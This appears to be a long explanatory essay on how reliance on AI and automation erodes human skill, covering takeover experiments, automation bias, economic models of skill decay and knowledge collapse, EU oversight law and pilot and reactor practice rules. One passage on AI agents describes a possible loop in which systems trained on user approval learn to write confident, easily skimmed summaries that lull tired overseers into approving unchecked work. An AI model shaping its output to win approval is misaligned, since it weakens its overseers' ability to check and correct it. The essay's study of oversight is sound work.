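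The economist Li Gan sorted 19,265 descriptions of work tasks into execution (producing a first version) and evaluation (judging whether it is correct and fit for use). But Gan and Gan point out that these descriptions cover what a job involves, not how much expertise people have, so they can't show whether someone who stops executing will remain good at evaluating. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives some reason to doubt it, since the programmers who had learned with AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors. But those programmers were new to the library, so the result applies better to beginners than to experts who have stopped practising.

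### Taking over after a failure

The older experiments mostly tested whether people could take over from a machine, which is harder than spotting that it has gone wrong. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then made the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do, and their understanding depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely understood less because they had gone from working through the problem to passively taking in information.

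In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber varied which parts of a task the computer did. Having the computer carry out the actions helped in normal operation but made it harder for people to recover when it failed.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They base it on a pooled analysis of 18 experiments that compared versions of a task with different degrees of automation (DOA). With more automation, people and machines together did better while the machine worked, but people did worse when it failed. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after people had to take over.

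The harm seemed to be greatest when the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information. Among experiments where it did both, the correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90. This would be a useful guide for designers, but only two experiments tested it.

Most of the participants were also students. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. One of those four tested how air traffic controllers took over the main task, and the degree of automation made no difference.

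The same two researchers then tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that more automation did not make the crews worse at handling a failure, and that their awareness of the situation improved.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The automation helped crews carry out test procedures, and it kept working while a valve elsewhere in the plant failed to close, so the crews never had to take over from it. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what those readings were. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

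The point about the valve is convincing, so the simulator study is not much evidence against the lumberjack effect. But evidence from professionals is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect may or may not hold in real workplaces. The experiments are good evidence that people with a few hours' training do worse at taking over from more automated systems, but much weaker evidence about people with years of experience.

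### Experts who defer to the machine

People can also fail to check work they could easily do themselves. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two reasons, automation bias and complacency. Complacency means watching the machine too little, and it happens when other tasks compete for people's attention.

Complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, even when people worked in teams. The physicist at the cancer hospital who felt that all the AI's suggestions had begun to look right may have had one of these problems, whether or not his skill had faded.

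Reviewers who keep their skills can still approve bad work. But a company that moves its experts from doing the work to checking it, on the theory that checking is easier, gives them the kind of task in which experts tend to defer to the machine.

Changing the order of work may help more than telling people to be careful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. At the water plant, the operator would write down a dose before looking at the controller's figure. This gives up some of the time the machine saves, but it keeps her in practice. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so a company might struggle to get its staff to use one.

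People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they have checked something. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues gave four maths problems to students and staff at a German institute, who could use ChatGPT. Only 48% of the answers to the hardest problem were right, but about 83% of the people who had used ChatGPT believed their answer was correct. Somewhat fewer thought they could prove it, so some people apparently knew they had not checked properly. Only 23 volunteers took part in this round of the study and there was no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

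### Adding a person's evidence to a checker's

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, model what happens when a skilled person and an automated checker look for the same errors. They measure how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work by d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure in psychology:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that she flags. The formula includes false alarms because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half the errors and flags 5% of sound work therefore has a d′ of 1.645, compared with 0 for a reviewer who is guessing.

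When sources of evidence are independent, their squared values add up:

total d′² = untrained person's d′² + what training adds + checker's d′²

In one of Gan and Gan's examples, an untrained person contributes 0.25, training adds 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. At a 5% false-alarm rate, staff catch 50% of errors without the checker (a total of 2.71) and about 91% with it (a total of 8.96).

The sum is too high if the person and the checker tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both rely on the same faulty manual, or if the person defers to the checker and ignores her own evidence. A company can look for these problems by testing its staff alone, the checker alone and the two together. If the two together score lower than the formula predicts, either their evidence overlaps or the staff are not making full use of it.

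### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

The better the checker, the less a company gains on an ordinary day from training its staff. Suppose the staff in that example had one more unit of skill, measured in d′². Without the checker, they would catch 61% of errors instead of 50%. With it, they would catch about 93% instead of 91%. With a much better checker, worth 16 units, they would catch 99.7% instead of 99.6%.

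Gan and Gan calculated how much skill a company would keep to minimise the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. They assumed that the company knows skills fade and the checker sometimes fails, and that it bears all the harm from missed errors. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill from training and practice (d′²) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
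|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, not from real companies. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, including a 15% loss of skill per period and a checker that is unavailable a fifth of the time. With the best checker, the company's staff end up little better at catching errors than untrained people, who would catch about 13%. Detection recovers after the failure because the company starts retraining at once and, in this version of the model, training begins to help in the next period.

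Over a long run, the company with the best checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the company with the weakest checker. But while the checker is out of action, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other company. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an error can do during an interruption. It would be especially worrying if someone were trying to slip errors past the staff, since they could wait for the checker to fail.

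Some tools make expert judgement more useful, which can happen in the model when the company tolerates very few false alarms and people catch fewer than half of the errors. Better tools therefore do not always leave people less skilled. A company can also become more cautious during an interruption. If the staff with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors when it first failed, instead of 21.5%, but they would also hold up that 20% of sound work.

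### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining often takes longer to help than it does in that version of the model. Suppose a company needs one unit of skill to catch enough errors, its staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the checker fails. The staff must then make decisions immediately and in each of the next three periods with only the skill they already have. If they start with 1 unit, they will have 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729, so they will fall short from the second decision onwards. To have enough at the fourth decision, they need a starting stock S such that

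S × 0.9³ ≥ 1, which means S ≥ 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The loss applies three times, not four, because the staff make the first decision before any more skill fades. In general, if a share q of the skill survives each period and training first helps after L periods, meeting a requirement of K takes a starting stock of K ÷ q^(L−1).

The skill required may be high. To catch 90% of errors without the checker at a 5% false-alarm rate, staff need a d′ of about 2.93. Beyond what an untrained person contributes, reaching that level takes 8.31 units of skill, more than three times what the company with the intermediate checker has. If staff lose 10% of their skill per period and there is a four-period delay, they would need 11.4 units at the start.

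The buffer can be smaller if new people are already being trained, if experts can come from elsewhere, or if checking by hand during the interruption quickly restores people's skill. A company that can safely postpone its decisions until the checker is working again may need no buffer. The water company can't postpone them for long, because the town needs water.

Gan and Gan suggest measuring skill by planting known errors in work and counting how many the staff catch without the checker. This would show whether a company's reserve of skill is roughly adequate, but a test with 100 faulty items and 100 sound ones is too imprecise to detect the skill lost in a single period. The method also covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

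### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, put people in an especially difficult position. A user has to pursue her own goal, keep track of the agent's plan, approve its actions and consider what might go wrong, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. After approving many requests in a row, people stop paying close attention. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that its code was correct if it passed the tests.

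Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and describe how this could get worse over time. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. A tired user may approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training could push the systems to write more such summaries. These would make it easier for users to approve things without thinking.

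This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it is happening. Their evidence that people lose skills includes the Polish colonoscopy study and the interviews about rusting intuition, neither of which settles whether AI caused a loss of skill. They also group tiredness, deference and lost skill together, although each needs a different remedy.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people documents to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan. This difference is real and shows that overseeing an agent is harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

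Their practical point is stronger. Having someone click "approve" does not show that anyone is checking the agent's output. A company could test this by planting errors in the output, as Gan and Gan suggest for other automated work.

### What European law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to interpret the system's outputs, intervene and override it.

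Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should keep their competence once AI does the routine work. It also does not specify how an organisation should verify that they could cope with part of the system out of action. If these rules covered the water company's controller, the company could have its most experienced operator oversee it. A regulator might reasonably decide that "necessary competence" means she must still be competent five years later, but the Act gives the company no test for this. By contrast, the American rules for airline pilots and reactor operators require recent practice.

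The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay the part that contains both articles, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay gives a European committee time to write standards on how to comply, which could include more detail on keeping people competent.

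A related duty already requires companies that provide or use AI to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". This might help an operator understand why her controller makes mistakes, but it would not keep her able to choose a dose without the controller.

### Proofs that a machine can check

If machines could check other machines' work with near certainty, it would matter much less whether people still could. For some properties of software, this is already possible. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps showing that a program has a certain property in every case the proof covers. A separate program called a proof checker tests each step and rejects any that does not follow from the rules, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

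Machine-checked proof is a good answer to the worry about lost skill when people can state exactly the property they want to check. Unlike a human reviewer, a proof checker is not affected by fatigue or by a confident explanation. A finished proof also outlasts the help of an ordinary checker, because it still holds for the software it covers if the checking service goes down, and only new changes have to wait.

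But a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error if its inputs stay below a set size. It would not show that the program gives correct results, or that larger inputs are safe.

Someone therefore has to check that the proof is about the right property. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order. A program that returned an empty list every time would pass, so the programmer also has to require that the list contain the same items as before. The defenders of checking as a separate skill are right about this case, because these two requirements are much easier to read than the program, and a reviewer could check them without being able to write the program herself.

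Requirements for a machine in the physical world are harder to get right. Suppose the water company had a proof that its controller always pumps the correct dose for the cloudiness the sensor reports. The proof would have held on the night silt coated the sensor, but the town would still have had no clean water. Somebody needed to ask what happens when the sensor is wrong.

An AI system could suggest that question, and might think of more possible faults than any one operator would. The company would still have to judge whether the list of faults was complete, and a proof checker cannot settle that because the answer depends on what can happen to the river and the equipment. Machine-checked proofs therefore greatly reduce the need for people who can inspect software line by line, but they do less to replace people who know how a plant can fail. Operators have often learned this by running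 the plant and dealing with its faults.

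## Whether firms and markets will keep enough human skill

Keeping people who know how a plant can fail costs money every year, and the benefit comes only when something goes wrong. A company may let their skill fade because it does not notice the loss. Several economic models from 2026 suggest the more troubling possibility that a company would accept the loss even if it foresaw it exactly. The models' results depend on assumptions about people and AI, and most of their numbers are illustrative.

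### How a well-informed firm can let skill fade

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a single worker and a decision-maker, either the worker or her manager, who chooses how much of her work to give to AI. In the first version of the paper, her output at any moment is

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here p is output, and u is how heavily she uses AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (for everything). S is her skill, measured as what she would produce alone. α is the part of the AI's contribution that is the same for every user, and β is how strongly the rest depends on the user's skill. γ makes each further bit of AI use less valuable than the last, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Filling in a standard report has a high α and a low β, since a beginner gets nearly as much from the AI as a senior partner does. Advising a client on strategy has a low α and a high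 β.

Her skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

where dS/dt is the rate of change, S̄ ("S-bar") is the highest skill she could reach, and κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If she gives half her work to AI indefinitely, her skill settles at half her potential.

The decision-maker wants the greatest total output over time but counts later output for less. With a discount rate of 0.1 a year, output ten years away counts for about 37% as much as the same output today.

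Suppose that α, β, γ and S̄ all equal 1, κ is 0.3, and the worker starts at full skill. Without AI she produces 1 a year for ever, which has a discounted value of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. With AI, the output formula simplifies to S + u − u². Using slightly more AI then raises output immediately by 1 − 2u for each unit of extra use. It also lowers her skill by 0.3 for each unit. A unit of lost skill costs 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5 in discounted output, because skill recovers at a rate of 0.3 and the future counts for less at a rate of 0.1. The best choice balances the gain and the cost:

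1 − 2u = 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, so u = 0.125

Output jumps to about 1.11 when she starts using the AI. Her skill then drifts down towards 0.875, and after about seven years her output drops below 1, the level she produced without the AI. It eventually settles near 0.98. Even so, the discounted value of using the AI is about 10.16, compared with 10 for working without it, so she knowingly accepts a small permanent loss in return for about seven years of higher output.

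In this example, a tool causes a long-run loss only if it is useful but not very good, with α between 0.75 and 1.25. A weaker tool is not worth using, and a stronger one raises output in the long run as well.

It is also greater for skills that people gain and lose slowly. With κ at 0.3, half of a lost skill comes back after about 2.3 years of normal practice. If losing or regaining half of a skill took 6.5 months, close to Tatel's estimate of how fast accuracy fades, the harmful range of α would shrink to between 0.93 and 1.07.

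### A manager who expects to move on

Now suppose a manager makes the choice with a discount rate of 0.5, so that output ten years away counts for less than 1% as much as output today. A manager who expects to change jobs in about two years might discount the future this heavily. The table compares the results.

| | No AI | Discount rate 0.1 | Discount rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use (u) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
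| Output at first | 1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | Never | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.875 | 0.6875 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Value to a patient worker (discount rate 0.1) | 10 | 10.16 | 9.80 |

By the manager's reckoning, the AI raises the value of the worker's output from 2.0 to about 2.2. But a patient worker ends up worse off than she would have been without the AI, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. This can happen even if the manager has no wish to control her, the motive Braverman attributed to employers, because the gains come before he leaves and most of the losses come afterwards.

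Long-term shareholders also lose when a manager lets staff skills decline, so they have a reason to stop him. Caosun and Aral suggest making part of a manager's bonus depend on how skilled the staff are several years later. The firm would have to measure that by testing people without AI, because output would look excellent for the first three years or so even if skills were declining.

Even a patient manager may choose too much AI if the worker values her skill for reasons the firm ignores. A software engineer in a city with many employers needs her skill to change jobs, so she will probably resist a way of working that erodes it. An engineer in a town with a single employer has less reason and less power to resist.

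Workers can also be short-sighted. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who finds it hard to turn down a quick reward. AI makes quick projects more likely to succeed, and so more tempting. She may be worse off even if she never uses the AI, because resisting the temptation takes more effort.

AI can also lead her to learn more. Without it, she may prefer to stay unskilled because the quick projects don't tempt her when she would probably fail at them. With AI, they tempt unskilled people too, so staying unskilled no longer helps her avoid the temptation.

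### A tool that helps beginners most

A tool with a low β helps weak workers more than strong ones, which at first narrows the gap between them. In Caosun and Aral's model, it can later widen the gap permanently, because the beginner uses the tool heavily, loses skill and then has reason to use it even more, while the expert has little use for it and keeps practising.

In one example, everyone could reach a skill level of 5. Anyone who starts below about 1.67 loses all skill and ends up producing 1.5 with the AI, while anyone who starts above that threshold reaches 5. The threshold is higher when the manager has a shorter time horizon, so the same beginner may become an expert under one manager but lose all her skill under another.

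In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), AI can also divide workers into a skilled group and an unskilled one, and more AI assistance can lower productivity when skill depends on effort or the AI is unreliable. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* describes a model by Bondi and Johnson in which AI can widen the skill gap. But Caosun and Aral derived their result by assuming that using AI never builds the skill it replaces, and the support agents and letter writers who learned from their AI tools are counterexamples.

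### Keeping workers as a reserve

In Caosun and Aral's model, the AI never breaks down. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, add breakdowns and separate two ways AI can improve. Capability is how much work the AI completes correctly when it functions, and reliability is how often it functions.

In this model, a firm decides how much to involve each worker, for example by having her review the AI's work or do some cases herself. The workers of interest are less productive than the AI, so involving them lowers output now. But it also makes them more skilled in the next period, when they may have to take over.

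Suppose an AI is down 10% of the time and completes 90% of the work when it is running. When it is down, a worker who can complete 50% of the work alone takes over. On average, the firm completes 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the work. If the worker could complete 70% alone, the average would rise by two percentage points. The gain would still be two points if the AI completed 95% of the work when running, but only one point if the AI were down half as often.

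A firm whose workers cannot leave therefore has less reason to maintain their skill as AI becomes more reliable, but not as it becomes more capable. In the model, this firm invests most in its weakest workers, because they have the most to learn and extra skill raises their wages less than it would raise an expert's. The firm raises their skill only to the level it needs in a breakdown.

In the model, investing in skill is worthwhile only if the AI breaks down quite often. In Singh and colleagues' example of this case, the AI fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second. If the failure rate were the same in both periods and their other numbers were unchanged, the firm would stop investing in anyone's skill once that rate dropped below about 14%. Many firms would refuse to buy an AI system that failed so often.

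The firm gives up so early partly because a breakdown costs it only the revenue from unfinished work. A breakdown at a water plant can do far more harm, much of it to the town. Gan and Gan assumed that a company bears all the harm from the errors it misses, but a company that bears only part of it will keep a smaller reserve than the town would want.

### When workers can leave

If workers can move to another employer, the firm has another reason to invest in them. In the model, two firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete by offering jobs that build skill. These jobs best attract workers who are nearly as productive as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and further skill raises their future wages more.

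Mobility can therefore shift investment from the weakest workers to the strongest of those who are still less productive than the AI. This happens only if workers care a good deal about what a job will teach them. If they care only a little, firms invest less than they would if nobody could leave, because a trained worker can take her skill elsewhere and the firm that trained her loses the benefit. The economist Gary Becker gave this explanation in 1962.

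Mobility also changes how firms respond to better AI. Greater capability now encourages them to involve workers, because Singh and colleagues assume that people learn more from an AI that is further ahead of them. Greater reliability can either encourage or discourage this. It reduces the need for a reserve, but they also assume that people learn best from a system that usually works and sometimes fails.

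In one example with two identical firms, one ends up building its workers' skill, while the other does nothing and later hires from the same pool of workers. The firm that does nothing earns 7.73 per worker, compared with 7.47 for the other. This shows how a firm could earn less than its competitor by training people, but the AI in the example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the example is a poor guide to how often this happens.

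A stranger assumption is that workers who are as good as the AI keep all their skill even if they stop practising, and that those just below its level lose very little. Research on skill decay gives no reason to expect this, because people forget when they stop practising, however good the machine is. An employer who relied on this part of the model might neglect the experts it was counting on.

Competition between firms may not correct the problem either. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) summarises a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which competition encourages firms to adopt more AI than is good for the economy as a whole. A firm that held back would bear the cost, while its rivals would share the benefit.

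### Knowledge that nobody is paid to produce

When a doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient. She may also learn something that would help other doctors if they read about it or heard it from her. She is rewarded almost entirely for treating the patient, so she has little reason to consider the benefit to others.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model on the difference between knowledge of a particular case and general knowledge that people share. They assume AI gives good advice about the particular case. People then have less reason to work things out for themselves, so they add less to the shared knowledge, which needs constant renewal because diseases, markets and technologies change.

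In simplified notation, the stock passes from one generation to the next like this:

next X = 1 ÷ [V + 1 ÷ (X + E)]

X is the precision of shared knowledge, and a higher X means people make smaller errors. E is how much the present generation's learning adds to X, and V is how much the world changes before the next generation arrives. If V is 0.1 and X starts at 2, X stays at 2 as long as each generation adds 0.5.

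If AI halves that contribution to 0.25, the stock drops to about 1.84 in the next generation. If people keep contributing 0.25, it eventually settles near 1.46. That is a serious loss, but shared knowledge survives. It collapses only if people learn less and less as the stock shrinks.

In the model, people put less effort into learning as the stock of general knowledge shrinks, because studying a particular case is less useful to someone who lacks the knowledge to make sense of it. When very little knowledge is left, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. Whether any knowledge survives depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage change in effort when the reward for learning changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock halves people's effort, so effort shrinks more slowly than the amount needed and the stock stops falling. With an elasticity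 of 6, effort drops to an eighth and knowledge dwindles to nothing.

Shared knowledge can collapse if the elasticity of effort with respect to the reward for learning is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Above that level, a society can keep its shared knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed, and once the AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting point. Below an elasticity of 4, better AI still reduces knowledge, but knowledge doesn't collapse at any finite level of accuracy.

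Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured this elasticity, but they expect it to vary a great deal. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and legal duties to meet, so they may keep learning even when an AI could answer for them. People who learn only to finish a task may stop much sooner.

The best evidence that people share less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month at the site's peak in 2014 to about 1,400 in July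 2026.

Programmers ask fewer questions in public. They may still be working things out in company chats and private documents, so the figures don't show how much less they are learning. Some may spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they find.

### A moratorium followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that society would be best off with moderately accurate AI advice. Where people would respond to the advice by cutting their own effort so much that shared knowledge could collapse, they propose that a regulator suspend the advice until that knowledge recovers, then allow it back with a permanent limit on its accuracy. The regulator could limit accuracy by adding random noise to the AI's recommendations.

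This means deliberately giving some patients worse advice to help later ones. The regulator would also need to know the elasticity to set the limit well. The calculation also ignores any welfare lost during the moratorium, because Acemoglu and colleagues rank policies by average welfare over an endless future, in which any temporary period has no weight. A fifty-year moratorium would therefore score as well as a five-year one.

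Kallel and El Louadi doubt that the policy is feasible. No company wants to make its own product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to join an agreement that limits it. They think it is more realistic to restrict advice within particular professions, some of which already have rules about it.

Better sharing of what people learn is a more attractive remedy, since it always raises welfare in the model. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. But pooling everything in one AI system could backfire. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

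### The missing older generation

In the collapse model, everyone lives for one period, and each generation consists of identical people who learn only for their own benefit. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real generations overlap. Older experts spend much of their time teaching and correcting others, and they still have their reasons to do so when an AI answers a beginner's question. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies pass on knowledge and help raise children after their own childbearing years.

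Even a few such people would add to shared knowledge in every period, so the stock could never fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues get the same result when they let AI add a fixed amount of new knowledge of its own.

This is a good argument against predicting total collapse but a weaker one against predicting a large decline, because a steady contribution can keep the stock of skill above zero and still leave it very low. Today's older experts started as beginners, so if beginners stop learning, there will be fewer experts to teach in thirty years unless schools or employers deliberately train them.

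Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff and shows how such a gap could open. AI first takes over the simpler tasks, so the firm needs fewer juniors. Later it takes over some of the seniors' tasks, which juniors can then do with its help. But juniors become senior only by practising on work the AI cannot do, and there is less and less of that work.

In the main version of this model, the firm runs short of senior staff in 2032. It loses about 1.5% of its work to the shortage by 2035 and 9% by 2050, so a manager might see little wrong for years. These dates depend heavily on how fast AI takes over the seniors' tasks, which Catrinescu had to assume. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 19% behind by June 2026. The model matches the direction of this change, but so do other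 explanations.

### When the AI no longer needs the worker

All these models assume that AI continues to need human skill in some way, and that is their weakest point. For Caosun and Aral, it comes down to whether the AI alone can produce more than the person ever could. If the worker hands over everything, u is 1 and her skill eventually falls to zero, which leaves an output of α − γ. This beats her best unaided output whenever

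α − γ > S̄

If α in the first example is 3 instead of 1, the best choice is now to give the AI all the work. Output jumps to 3, then settles at 2 as she loses all her skill. That is still twice what she could produce alone, so the firm has no reason to regret the loss.

The AI doesn't have to improve much for the long-run loss to disappear. In the first example, output stays at or above 1 if α rises by 12.5% by the time her skill has settled, provided she doesn't use the AI more heavily. If she uses it more as it improves, a rise of 25% is enough. Her output would take about seven years to drop below its old level, and AI has improved much faster than this requires. Caosun and Aral keep α fixed but acknowledge that a rising α could move firms out of the harmful range.

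A firm may still want a human reserve in case the AI fails. Suppose the AI produces 2 units a day but fails on one day in a hundred, and that a skilled person could produce 1 unit on that day. Her skill then adds an average of 0.01 units a day, about half a percent of the firm's output, so no firm would pay much for it. But if each failure also caused 1,000 units' worth of damage that she could prevent, her skill would be worth about 10 units a day, five times what the AI produces.

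As AI improves, the economic case for keeping people skilled depends less on ordinary output and more on rare, costly failures. The case is strongest for work such as running a water plant or flying an aircraft, and weak for writing routine letters. Even at the water plant, people would have to be a better or cheaper reserve than a second AI system of a different design. And if the company doesn't pay for most of the damage from a failure, it will weigh a skilled worker's wages mainly against her small contribution to ordinary output.

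The collapse model depends on human skill in a different way, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone with no general knowledge. That is plausible for an investor weighing a recommendation, but much less so for a patient, who can benefit from the right pill without knowing how it works, or when an AI makes the investment itself. If advice remains useful without general knowledge, people could lose that knowledge and still be fairly well off as long as the AI worked.

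AI can also produce general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and similar systems for mathematics and weather forecasting. In the numerical example, an AI that added 0.25 per generation would fully make up for the human learning it had displaced, and the stock would stay at 2. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create new knowledge where a machine can check the result, as in formal proofs, but they think this is less likely where checking is slow or expensive.

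The collapse model may also understate the danger by assuming that each generation inherits shared knowledge without having to study. Real people have to learn what is in the textbook, which is why Russell worries that knowledge could survive on paper after nobody understands it. It would count as a success in the model if an AI kept adding to medical knowledge while fewer and fewer doctors could follow it.

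### What researchers would need to measure

A firm could in principle measure Caosun and Aral's α and β by having workers with different levels of skill do the same tasks, first alone and then with the AI doing as much as it can. If the best unaided workers also get the best results with the AI, β is high and their skill still matters. If everyone gets the same result with the AI, β is close to zero. The table lists this and other measurements that would show which model applies to a given workplace.

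| What to measure | Why it matters | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How much results with AI depend on the user's skill | If they hardly do, the firm loses little ordinary output when skill fades | Test people of different skill on the same tasks, with and without AI |
| What the AI produces alone, and how fast this improves | Above a certain level, lost skill no longer lowers output | Repeat the same tasks with each new version and no human help |
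| How fast experienced workers lose and regain skill | Slow recovery makes the long-run loss more likely | Retest the same people without AI for several years |
| How often the AI fails, for how long, and at whose cost | A human reserve is worth keeping only if failures are common or costly | Keep a log of failures and near misses, including harm to outsiders |
| How far ahead managers plan | Short horizons lead to heavier use of AI | Randomly assign managers to short-term or long-term bonuses and compare |
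| Whether workers leave jobs that teach them little | Firms have more reason to build skill if they do | Compare resignations between teams that use AI differently |
| How much less people learn and share when AI improves | Acemoglu and colleagues' collapse depends on it | Compare groups that get an AI assistant at different times |

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) adds that researchers need long-term records of who uses AI and how persistently, together with tests that score everyone's unaided skill on one scale. Such records would also help test Lambiotte's (2026) result, in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, that losing skill can make widespread adoption hard to reverse.

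Learning and sharing are probably the hardest to measure. Because companies introduce AI assistants at different times, Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing how much their staff contribute to public forums and documentation. They warn that this would capture only what people share in public, and only their short-term response. The collapse model depends on how much people learn over generations, when habits and institutions have had time to adjust.

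Unaided skill is easier to test. Even a firm that has no record of how well its staff performed before it adopted AI can learn something from an unplanned outage, because everyone has to work without AI on the same day. If experienced staff then do no better than recent recruits, either the job never required much skill or the experienced staff have lost the skill they had.

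## Whether skill can be maintained or rebuilt

Regulators can require firms to maintain skills they seldom need and would otherwise have too little reason to keep. The United States does this for nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots. Its rules are mostly about how recently someone has done the job, which is easier to check than how well they would do it with the automation off.

### What the practice rules count

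The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a colleague's direction before returning to duty, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

The tour and handovers help an operator rebuild what Bainbridge called a running picture of the plant. The shifts are weaker evidence of skill, because an operator could spend all of them watching a reactor that needs no intervention. According to Gan and Gan, other rules require every licensed operator to take an operating test each year and to practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. That practice doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to specify.

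The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings within the preceding 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument landing in the worst conditions the airline may operate in. Flying Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls this a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights, and many domestic pilots had to do the same during the pandemic.

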